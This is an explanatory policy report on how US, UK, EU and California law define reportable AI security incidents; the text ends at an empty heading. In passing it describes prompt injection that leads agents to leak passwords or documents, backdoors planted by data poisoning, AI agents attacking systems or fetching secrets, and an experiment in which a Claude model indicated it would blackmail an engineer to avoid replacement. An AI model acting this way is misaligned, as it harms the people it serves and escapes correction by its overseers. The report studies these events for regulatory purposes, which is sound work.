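# What Counts as a Significant AI Security Incident

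## What a security incident is, and how AI systems are attacked

In computing, a security incident is an event that compromises or actually jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. Many laws require organisations to report such events, but only above some level of seriousness, because any large network has small ones all the time. There is no agreed level for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Lawmakers wrote most existing rules with ordinary software in mind, but utilities, hospitals and banks have begun to rely on AI, and a few companies hold models whose theft could have consequences well beyond the company.

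Suppose a water company uses an AI model to predict which pumps will fail, and an engineer finds that an outsider has changed some of the maintenance records the model was trained on. The pumps are running and no household has lost water, but nobody can yet tell whether the model has given bad advice, or for how long. The company has to decide that day whether to report, because reporting deadlines can be short. A bill now before the UK Parliament would require organisations to report a qualifying incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, with a fuller report due within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Whether the altered records qualify depends on how the law defines an incident, what the outsider did to the model, and whether the company and its suppliers are on the regulator's list.

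### Events, vulnerabilities, near misses and incidents

Confidentiality means that only people entitled to see information can see it. Integrity means that data and systems stay free of unauthorised changes, and availability means that they work when someone needs them. At the water company, the outsider compromised the integrity of the records by changing them. He may also have breached confidentiality, if he copied the records he changed. Availability has not been affected so far.

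An event is anything that happens on a system, such as a login, an alert or a crash, and most events are insignificant. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. If the engineer had found only that the records database lacked a password, that would have been a vulnerability. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Miller describes one at his own AI firm, HelmGuard, in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the broadcaster LBC. A piece of AI software tried to fetch secrets from the firm's live systems, but the firm's defences stopped it.

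The hard part of the definition is "actual jeopardy", which separates an incident from a near miss, and countries draw that line differently. CIRCIA, the US reporting law for critical infrastructure, requires an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority," a system or the information on it, as quoted in the National Law Review (2026). The UK bill is broader. Comms Council UK (2026), a telecoms trade body, described it in January as covering events that could affect a system even if no data has been compromised. HelmGuard's blocked attempt might qualify under that wording, but Miller reads the bill as leaving such cases to voluntary reporting.

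### What there is to attack

Most current AI uses machine learning, in which computers find patterns in data without a person programming each rule. The examples a model learns from are its training data. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. For practical purposes, the weights are the model, so anyone who copies them can run it on suitable hardware where the developer can't monitor it.

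People use a language model by sending it a text prompt. The model usually reads more than the user typed, because the surrounding software adds emails, web pages or company documents. It cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions contained in this added text. An AI agent is a model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, describes agents as having a goal, authority and the autonomy to act without human operators. An agent may run code, send messages or change settings, so an attacker who misleads it can use its permissions as well as influence what it writes.

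Two public catalogues give the standard names for attacks on AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks mainly by whether the attacker aims to damage availability, integrity or privacy. Its privacy category covers much of what security people call confidentiality. *ATLAS* (2020), maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, follows the attacker's progress. Its release 2026.07 has 16 tactics, from reconnaissance through initial access to exfiltration (getting stolen material out) and impact.

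Model theft is the unauthorised copying of a model, which is an attack on confidentiality. A thief can break in and take the weights, which MITRE covers under exfiltration, or query the model many times and build an imitation from its answers. Vassilev and colleagues call the second method model extraction and class it as a privacy compromise.

Data poisoning is tampering with training or reference data to make a model behave as the attacker wants. It is mainly an attack on integrity. The attacker may target particular inputs or plant a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour when a hidden trigger appears. Poisoning can also make a model too unreliable to use, so the NIST taxonomy lists it under availability as well.

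In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. This can compromise any of the three properties. Hidden text in a supplier's email might lead an agent to forward passwords (confidentiality), alter an order (integrity) or repeat a useless task until the service stalls (availability). NIST's index lists prompt injection under all three and under misuse, because NIST's term also covers users who write prompts to get around a model's restrictions.

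The compromise of an AI-dependent service is an attack on a service that relies on an AI model to work properly. An attacker who takes the model's provider offline makes the model unavailable to every customer at once. One who breaks into the provider's systems and changes the model's answers damages integrity, and one who reads what customers send to the model damages confidentiality.

Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice that the page where this index begins contains an error, which will be corrected in a later edition. The report's chapter headings support the index's main classifications. Model extraction is listed under privacy attacks, poisoning has a section on availability, and indirect prompt injection has a section on each of the three properties.

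An attack on a model can also outlast the break-in that made it possible. MITRE lists poisoned training data and manipulated models among the ways an intruder can keep access to a system after restarts and password changes. The water company could close the outsider's account within the hour and still be running a model trained on false records. MITRE also notes that agents are attractive targets for an intruder moving through a network, since they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

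Neither catalogue determines how serious an attack is. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable because that depends on the application. MITRE labels each technique "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", but these labels describe the technique's maturity, not the damage in a given case. The NIST taxonomy also leaves out failures that no attacker caused, such as plain inaccuracy. It has no entry for a provider taking down its own service with a bad update, even though this harms availability as much as many attackers could.

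Attackers also use AI as a tool against ordinary systems, which is different from attacking an AI system. MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October release notes for ATT&CK, its general catalogue of hacking methods, record an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. A breach of this kind does not need a new definition of an incident merely because the attackers used AI.

### Three ways AI meets critical infrastructure

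Critical infrastructure means the systems and services whose loss would seriously damage public safety, security or the economy. Each jurisdiction has its own list of them. The simplest case is AI used as a component inside a utility, a hospital or a bank. The pump model is one example, and POST mentions others, including tools that summarise incidents for security teams and recommend responses. If such a component fails, the harm appears in the operator's service, and the operator already has a regulator. But the failure is hard to notice, because a model that gives slightly worse advice doesn't set off an alarm.

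When many operators share an AI service, a failure at its provider reaches all of them at once, and no single operator sees its full extent. In the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026), Nikhil Rathi, who heads the Financial Conduct Authority, warns that one failure at a supplier shared by thousands of firms can spread across the financial system. This risk predates AI. An attack on Synnovis, a pathology company that serves the National Health Service, led to the cancellation of about 11,000 appointments at an estimated public cost of £32.7 million, according to the government announcement cited in Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

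AI models are also assets worth protecting in themselves. If someone copies the weights of a very capable model, service to customers continues as before. The harm comes from what the thief can then do with the model, perhaps months later and in another country. Under rules that measure an incident by disruption, the theft will count for little or nothing on the day it happens, and much of the disagreement about thresholds comes from this case.

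### What the law recognises today

Reporting duties apply to organisations in listed sectors. A presidential directive set out the American list of 16 sectors, and a later memorandum repeated it. The list includes energy, financial services, healthcare and information technology, as the National Law Review reports, but it does not name AI. A hospital's diagnostic model is therefore covered because the hospital is, while an AI developer is most plausibly covered as an information technology company.

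The European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity directive lists cloud computing providers and data centre providers under digital infrastructure, one of its sectors of high criticality, but it has no sector for AI. Finance has a further law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), under which European supervisors designate the technology suppliers that the financial system cannot easily do without. They had designated 19 by July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026).

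Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 cover operators in energy, transport, water and health, as well as cloud computing services, online marketplaces and search engines, but not data centres. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would make data centres an essential service from a capacity of 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts where a company runs the site only for its own needs, and the communications regulator Ofcom would supervise them day to day, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Microsoft has asked for an exclusion for data centres that serve only as infrastructure for another regulated service, since a cloud company might otherwise owe the same duties twice.

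A less conspicuous power in the bill may matter more for AI providers. Regulators could designate a company as a "critical supplier" if it sells directly to an essential service and an incident at the company could seriously disrupt that service. Mondaq's *United Kingdom Proposes Changes In The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* notes that NIS2 has no equivalent. The description of a critical supplier doesn't mention AI, but a model provider that several water companies or hospitals depended on would seem to fit it.

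The bill is not yet law. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). Comms Council UK expected royal assent by the middle of 2026, but the Commons did not consider the Lords' amendments until 24 November 2026. The Lords are due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter.

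Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI cyber security incidents occur, leaving the detail to secondary legislation and consultation. Miller says the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He also says that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller is not neutral, since his firm monitors AI agents and he wants a stronger law. Still, a clause is hard for anyone to apply within 24 hours if the minister proposing it can't readily give an example.

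British finance also has its own list. In July 2026 the Treasury designated Oracle and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as critical third parties. In November it added five more firms, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine, as Wraight reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). Oversight covers only the services these firms sell to the financial sector. Parliament's Treasury Committee welcomed the July designations and said the government may in time need to consider specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

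On both sides of the Atlantic, the law covers operators that use a model, and in Europe it also explicitly covers the cloud providers that run it. It covers the company that made the model less clearly. A developer that rents all its computing may not have to report an incident under the rules that apply to its cloud provider.

### What a threshold has to decide

A threshold is the test an event must meet before a duty to report or a given response applies. Thresholds determine who must be told, whether that is a regulator, the customers or the public, and how strongly to respond, which governments and companies often grade on severity scales. An event can warrant a strong response without requiring a report, or the reverse. The water company would be wise to take its model out of service this morning even if it owes nobody a report, and another company might have to report a breach that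 it closed in ten minutes.

There are four competing views on where to set the threshold for a significant AI incident. The first is that the ordinary rules for cyber incidents are enough, because a compromised model is a compromised computer system and regulators already know how to judge those. The second is that an event should count only once it has caused serious harm, such as death, major damage or the prolonged loss of an essential service. The third is that certain events, most clearly the theft of a powerful model's weights, should be reportable whether or not they cause harm. The fourth and most demanding is that developers and operators should also report near misses and warning signs, so that others can act before harm occurs.

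## The view that ordinary cyber-incident rules are enough

On this view, a regulator would judge an attack on an AI model by its effect on systems and services, just as it would judge an attack on a payroll program or any other cyber incident.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, took a position close to this view after a run of security breaches at AI companies in 2026. In the best-known case, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, accept that legislators are right to worry about such breaches and urge them to base AI security rules on best practices. Two months later, McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, added that good security practices for the problem have long existed, though it may feel new because it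 involves AI. This position supports ordinary reporting rules only indirectly, because best practices mostly concern how to protect a system, and a company that follows them all can still have a breach whose significance it must judge.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in September 2026 that he was not sure anyone needed to "reinvent the wheel", according to Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026). He thinks the legal system for cyberattacks works well and should be enforced and adapted to AI. Townhall is a conservative outlet that opposes new AI regulation, but it quotes Delangue directly, and his company was the victim of the attack. The interviewer had asked him about penalties for attackers, so his answer does not show that the rules on reporting incidents are adequate.

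The better arguments for the view are practical. Rules that name no technology go out of date slowly. Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its wording still fits many attacks on language models because it describes what happens to a system. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has to turn the law into detailed rules, defended this approach in *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024). It declined to limit reports to a list of attack methods, since one purpose of the reports is to reveal methods it doesn't yet know about. It also declined to limit them to "critical" systems, so companies don't have to decide in advance which systems those are. That choice suits AI, because a company may not realise how much it depends on a model until the model goes wrong.

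Operators also already have staff who do this work. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that many organisations have internal procedures for grading the severity of a security event, and that cleared defence contractors must already report cyber incidents to their department within 72 hours. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) similarly says that securing AI looks no different from securing any other business software. A security team that has rehearsed one procedure will probably handle an attack on a model better by following it than by switching to a new one.

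Running two definitions side by side is also a problem. Suppose an intruder enters a hospital's network, copies patient records and alters a diagnostic model. Under a separate AI rule, the hospital might have to divide this single attack into a cyber part and an AI part, each with its own threshold, deadline and regulator, while its staff were still trying to get the intruder out.

### The American proposal

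CISA's proposal keeps CIRCIA's requirement that an incident actually jeopardise a system or its information without lawful authority. The general American definition of an incident also includes occurrences that "imminently" jeopardise a system, but Congress told CISA to leave those out. An organisation under the rule would have to report only a "substantial" incident, meaning one that leads to at least one of four results:

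- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the organisation's systems or network;
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operational systems and processes;
- a disruption of its ability to carry on its business or industrial operations, or to supply its goods or services;
- unauthorised access to its systems or private information through a compromised cloud provider, managed service provider or other data host, or through the supply chain.

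CISA sets no numerical thresholds for "substantial" or "serious". It expects whether an incident qualifies to depend on factors such as the type, volume, impact and duration of the loss. An attack that keeps customers from a service for an extended period would normally count, whereas one that takes down a public website for a few minutes would not. The statute uses no such adjective in the third test, but CISA reads it as requiring some level of significance.

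CISA interprets the fourth test as having no such level, so any unauthorised access through a supplier would meet it. It reasons that an attack through a shared supplier can do national damage even when each customer barely notices. The attacks on customers of the software firms SolarWinds and Kaseya were among the main reasons Congress passed the law.

In every case the result must have occurred. If a firewall stops the attack, or antivirus software quarantines a malicious file before it runs, the organisation owes no report. CISA thinks it can raise the threshold above the minimum that Congress wrote but can't lower it, so Congress would have to amend CIRCIA to cover near misses.

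The proposal excludes three kinds of event. The first is lawful activity by American government bodies, such as a search under a warrant. The second is an incident that someone causes in good faith while doing what the system's owner asked, such as a contractor misconfiguring a device or an authorised security test going wrong. The third is a threat to disrupt a system to extort money, if the disruption never happens. A victim that pays must still report the payment, even if the attack itself falls below the threshold.

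An organisation would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. It would have to report even if it is uncertain of the cause, as long as it reasonably believes that someone may have acted without lawful authority, because CISA wants to warn other possible victims early. It would also have to send updates when it learns something substantially new, until it tells CISA that the incident is over.

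An AI developer could fall under these duties even if the rule never mentions AI. The proposal covers any organisation in a critical infrastructure sector that is too large to be a small business, as well as companies of any size that knowingly provide information technology to the federal government. CISA put the total at about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). A large developer whose model weights were stolen would probably have to report the theft, because CISA typically regards a meaningful theft of data as a substantial loss of confidentiality.

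None of this is in force. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes September Date for Final Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*. In May 2026, CISA (2026) invited further comments on "refining the scope and burden" of the proposal, and held town hall meetings in June. The lawyers Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, saw those meetings as a sign of how the final text might differ. CISA sent that text to the White House for review on 1 October. It was still there on 11 November, and its final provisions were unknown, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

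CISA could therefore still change the four tests. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) recounts that some companies told CISA its definition would bring in too many low-impact reports. CISA can respond by raising the threshold. The 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines are less likely to change, because the statute sets them.

### The European test

The European Union's general test is in Article 23 of the NIS2 directive. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe operational disruption of the organisation's services or financial loss to it. It is also significant if it has caused, or could cause, considerable material or non-material damage to other people or companies. The European Commission has added numerical thresholds for cloud companies and some other digital providers, but most sectors use the general wording.

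Under Article 23, organisations report significant incidents in stages. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, the organisation sends an early warning that states whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact. The final report, with the likely root cause, is due a month after that notification. If the incident is still going on by then, the organisation sends a progress report instead, and the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

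The words "capable of" matter for AI. An operator that finds a tampered model before it has done damage may have to report it in Europe, where the test is what the tampering could have caused. Under the American proposal, the operator could wait until one of the four results occurred. This weakens the argument for keeping a single definition, because a company that works on both continents already has to judge the same event under two.

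### CISA's own definition for AI

CISA has also published a definition specifically for AI, in a playbook from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA and private companies share information about threats. NIST's *AI Incident Response* quotes the definition in full. An AI cybersecurity incident is an event that, without lawful authority, "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, any other system it enables or creates, or the information held on any of these systems.

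Most of this definition is the general American one with "AI system" added, which lends some support to the view that a separate definition is unnecessary. But the additions are useful. They make clear that an incident can happen to a model, so a security team need not argue about whether a file of weights is an information system. The definition also covers systems that depend on the model, where trouble will often show first. And it restores "imminently", so a serious attack that is about to succeed counts.

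The definition creates no duty to report and no test of seriousness. CISA describes its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) as a set of voluntary processes for sharing information. The playbook points companies to the agency's web form for voluntary reports of cyber incidents and vulnerabilities, so in practice AI incidents are reported the same way as other cyber incidents. MeriTalk reports that CISA's updated form of November 2026 has questions based on MITRE's general ATT&CK catalogue. ATT&CK suits break-ins better than poisoned training data, which MITRE covers in a separate AI catalogue. A company using the ordinary form could therefore struggle to describe what had happened to its model.

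### A forecasting model that is slightly wrong

Suppose an electricity company uses a model to predict the next day's demand, and someone alters it so that its forecasts are 2% too low. When the true peak is 5,000 megawatts, the company plans for 4,900 and has to buy the missing 100 at short notice. This goes on for three weeks. No customer loses power, and nobody is suspicious at first, because the model has often been off by 2% before. Then an engineer notices that all the recent forecasts were too low, and finds that the model file differs from the version the company approved.

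If someone changed the file without authority, the change is a cyber incident under CISA's proposal because it damaged the integrity of information on the company's system. The company still has to work out whether the incident is substantial.

On the first test, the three-week duration suggests a substantial loss of integrity, but the small size of the error suggests otherwise. CISA's examples help little because they mostly concern encrypted systems, stolen data and services that customers can't reach. If the intruder could enter the network throughout those weeks, the company would report the intrusion, because CISA would typically treat persistent access as a substantial loss of confidentiality. The forecasts would hardly affect that decision. If the attacker never entered the network and only fed false readings into an outside data source from which the model learns, the company would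 still have to decide whether a 2% error is substantial.

The second test depends on how much the error weakened the company's ability to cope with trouble. Each day it had 100 megawatts less in reserve than it believed. On most days that only costs money, but if a large power station had failed during those weeks, the company would have had less spare power to replace it. CISA is willing to count added risk as an impact in at least one case, a higher chance of releasing a hazardous chemical. However, its discussion of the test refers to an incident that "noticeably" increases the chance, while its list of examples uses "significantly". The effect of a 2% error could easily be noticeable but not significant. CISA also lists incidents that compromise a computer system performing reliability tasks for the bulk power grid. A company whose grid operators act directly on the forecasts would therefore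 have more reason to report than one that uses them only to buy power.

The third test probably isn't met, because electricity reached everyone and buying some of it late is an ordinary business cost. The company's response could change that, because CISA would count a shutdown that the victim orders to contain a malicious attack. If the company took its forecasting system offline and then had to cut supplies to some customers, it would have a disruption to report.

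The fourth test depends on how the attacker got in. If he used a login stolen from the company's managed service provider, any access is enough, however small the error, but the test doesn't apply if he guessed an employee's password. The test is harder to apply if the model was already altered when it arrived from its supplier. CISA's closest example is a tampered software update that gives an outsider access to the company's systems. But the fourth test requires unauthorised access, and an altered model can produce false forecasts without letting anyone in.

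The company also has to decide when its 72 hours began. Forecasting models often get worse for innocent reasons, such as a change in customers' habits, so a run of low forecasts alone would not give an engineer reason to believe that anyone had broken the law. The 72 hours probably start when she finds that the file doesn't match. By then the model has been wrong for three weeks, and a fast reporting deadline does not shorten that time.

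Under NIS2 the company would have a stronger reason to report. It has lost money, and it would have to consider what the altered forecasts could have done under worse conditions as well as what they did. But it would still have to estimate those possible effects, and two competent engineers could reach different answers.

### Whether loss of integrity covers bad behaviour

The forecasting case at least involves an altered file, but AI security incidents often don't. When a hidden instruction in an email leads an AI agent to send out confidential documents, the attacker has not logged in to anything, the model's weights are unchanged, and the agent has used permissions that the company gave it. Critics can fairly object that the language of intruders and damaged systems fits such an event badly. Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, worries more broadly that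 "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices in the debate in Congress over who should control frontier AI.

Defenders of the ordinary rules reply that loss of integrity already covers this. CISA uses NIST's definition of integrity, which includes guarding against improper modification of information. An attacker who gets a false forecast into a company's planning system, or a false order into its accounts, has improperly modified information there, and it shouldn't matter that the attacker did it through a model. The agent that sends out documents is a simpler case, because that is a loss of confidentiality. NIST's working categories support the reply, since they list prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft under AI cybersecurity incidents.

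The reply is convincing for attacks, but not for a model that malfunctions without an attacker. NIST puts harm of that kind in a separate category, "AI-induced incidents", which result from misuse or malfunction. CIRCIA also leaves out such malfunctions. Once a company knows that nobody acted without lawful authority, it has nothing to report, even if a badly trained model has caused a blackout. Defenders can answer that a blackout caused by a faulty model is a matter for the electricity regulator, just like one caused by a faulty electrical transformer. That seems reasonable where such a regulator exists and has the power to demand an explanation.

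The remaining difficulty is measurement. An operator can count the hours a service was down or the records a thief copied, but there is no comparable unit for how much integrity a model has lost. A 2% error may be tolerable in a demand forecast but dangerous in a drug dose. CISA's proposal leaves this to each company's reasonable judgment and encourages unsure companies to report anyway or ask CISA.

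## The view that serious harm must have occurred

Requiring serious harm avoids much of this measurement problem, because deaths, injuries and wrecked equipment are easier to measure than a model's loss of integrity. The electricity company whose forecasts ran 2% low would not have to report the error under such a rule, since it caused no injuries or damage. The European Union included this requirement in its AI Act of 2024, and California adopted most of it a year later.

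### How California came to require harm

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models. He accepted that California might need its own law but wanted it to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, followed it with SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. In July 2025 the new bill still listed unauthorised access to a model's weights as a reportable event, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. By September, such access was reportable only if it resulted in death or bodily injury.

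The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), lists this change among several that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, more bluntly attributes the law's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee gives no separate reason for requiring harm, but the opponents' other objections suggest a reasonable case for it.

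A large developer that fails to report can owe a penalty of up to $1 million. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the committee that this could punish a developer acting in good faith for a paperwork error. Such errors are most likely where the duty depends on a prediction, such as what a thief might do with a stolen model, and less likely where it depends on whether someone has died, which is rarely in dispute. In Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association made the related complaint that the bill was "untethered to measurable standards" and its reporting duties were vague.

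Developers also deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it. The committee describes an experiment in which researchers told a Claude model that an engineer who was having an affair was about to replace it, and the model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. Anthropic, the model's developer, published the result. If companies had to report such findings as incidents, the company that tested most thoroughly would have the worst record. But lawmakers can protect testing without requiring that an incident cause harm before it counts. SB 53 has an exception for deceptive behaviour that a developer sets out to elicit in an evaluation.

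A narrow duty is also easier for a small agency to administer. California's Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report that a developer files, and it can look into a few grave cases more thoroughly than hundreds of doubtful ones. The European Commission similarly warns in its September 2025 *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* that, without a filter for seriousness, authorities could receive a flow of reports that call for no action.

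### The OECD's grades of harm

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes AI hazards from AI incidents by whether harm has occurred. An AI hazard is an event in which the development or use of an AI system is potentially harmful. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment.

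A serious AI incident involves a more severe form of the same harms, such as a death or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The OECD's highest grade is the AI disaster, a serious incident that disrupts a community or society, possibly beyond its capacity to cope.

Under the OECD's definitions, the water company with the altered maintenance records has a hazard while the pumps keep running. If the model overlooks a failing pump and a street loses its water for an afternoon, the company has an incident. If somebody dies as a result, the incident is serious. The definitions impose no duties, so a legislature still has to decide which grade requires a report.

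### Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines in nearly the OECD's words. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and running essential utilities. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models report under Article 55 instead, guided by a code of practice.

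The definition begins with "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system". The Act does not define "incident", and the Commission's examples are ordinary: a misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy, temporary downtime or unexpected behaviour. Nearly any fault can therefore meet this part of the definition, and whether the provider must report it depends on the harm that follows.

The fault must "directly or indirectly" lead to that harm. The Commission asks whether the harm would have happened without the fault, and it accepts a likely causal link. If a system misreads a medical scan and the patient is harmed because a doctor relied on that reading, the system has indirectly caused the harm. The Commission would exclude cases caused by users operating the system in unexpected ways. None of its examples of causation involves an attacker, although the test would seem to cover a model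 that an outsider had altered.

One of four kinds of harm must then result.

The **death or serious harm to health** criterion is easier to meet than its wording suggests. One affected patient is enough, and under the draft, serious harm can include temporary impairment of a bodily function, a hospital stay, a longer stay than planned, or a serious psychological illness.

**Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** A disruption can be serious if it threatens life or physical safety, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activity. To be irreversible, it must leave damage that is hard or impossible to undo. The Commission's examples include contaminated water, essential records that nobody can reliably restore, specialised equipment that is not readily available, and a power substation that would take years to replace.

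The word "irreversible" excludes many serious disruptions. Suppose the water company's model overlooks a failing pump and a town has no water for three days, until engineers fit a spare. This disruption is serious, but it probably fails the test because the supply is restored. It could pass if the pump were specialised equipment that the company couldn't readily obtain. A cyberattack that blacks out a region for a day but leaves the equipment intact would also fall outside this limb, though it might fall within the first if a resident were harmed because their medical equipment lost power.

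Legislators left the word "serious" out of the criterion on **infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights**, but the Commission would still count only significant, large-scale interference with rights. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. An attacker could produce that result by poisoning the system's training data, but for most security incidents this criterion will not be the deciding one.

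The Commission would count property damage as serious harm if it leaves the property unfit for its intended use. The cost isn't decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. For environmental harm, authorities would consider how extensive the damage is, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

These readings are more precise than the Act, but they weaken the claim that harm is simple to verify. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticized the definition because so many of its terms are vague or undefined.

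### Deadlines and exceptions under Article 73

A provider must report a serious incident immediately, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died. It is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", one that harms people's collective interests across several member states. Two days will often be too short to establish that a disruption is irreversible, so the Commission would have the provider send an incomplete report first.

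The organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must tell the provider at once. The Commission takes that to mean within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

Where other European laws already require an equivalent report, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission applies this limit to high-risk AI in digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, because operators there already report under NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER). CER requires notice within 24 hours of an incident that significantly disrupts an essential service or could do so. A similar limit applies to financial firms that report under DORA and to makers of medical devices. AI built into cars, aircraft and ships falls outside Article 73 altogether.

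This means the infrastructure limb would rarely apply in the sectors where it would matter most. The water company would report the three-day outage under NIS2, which doesn't require the disruption to be permanent. NIS2 may not apply to the company's AI supplier, yet the Commission's reading would seem to excuse the supplier from reporting the outage under the AI Act as well. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission tells providers to treat an event as a serious incident if they learn that a customer has reported it under NIS2 and the disruption is irreversible. It doesn't explain how the two passages fit together.

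When the European Commission published its draft guidance, it invited comments until 7 November 2025 and gave August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty, according to its *AI Act* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. But the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as the National Law Review reported that month. Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, so its reporting duty should in practice be postponed to those dates too.

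### What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that most of the law's duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The duty to report incidents applies regardless of revenue, but according to the committee, only the larger companies can be penalised for failing to report.

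A critical safety incident is any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

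A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion. An autonomous cyberattack that caused $900 million of damage and injured nobody would therefore not belong in the second category.

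The 50-person figure does not apply to stolen weights or loss of control, where one bodily injury is enough. But if no one is injured, even the theft of a complete frontier model does not have to be reported under the first category. The fourth category does not fit the harm view, because a model's deception can be reportable before it harms anyone.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

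The faster 24-hour deadline applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, so it can miss imminent harm. If a developer learns that thieves have copied its model and plan to use it in an attack tomorrow, the deadline doesn't apply, because nobody has been injured yet and the theft doesn't meet the first category. The committee's example of when to alert the police is a developer discovering that its model helped someone develop a bioweapon, but that discovery may not qualify either if nobody has used the weapon. A sensible company would call the police anyway, but a legal duty exists partly to bind companies that are slow or afraid of publicity.

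### New York and Illinois

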